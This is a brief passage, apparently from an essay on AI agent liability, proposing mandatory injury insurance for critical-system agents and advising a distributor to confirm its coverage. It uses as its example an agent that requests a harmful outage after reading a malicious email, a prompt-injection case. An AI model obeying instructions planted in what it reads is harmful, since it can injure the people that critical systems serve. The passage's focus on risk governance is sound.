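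For critical systems, governments could require builders and operators to carry minimum insurance for death and injury, as most countries do for drivers. This would be premature if no insurer would sell it, although insurers' refusal would itself be a reason to worry about the agent. The distributor can ask its insurer now, in writing, whether its policy covers an injury from an outage that its agent requested through a valid account after reading a malicious email. It should ask the builder for the same confirmation before renewing the contract.
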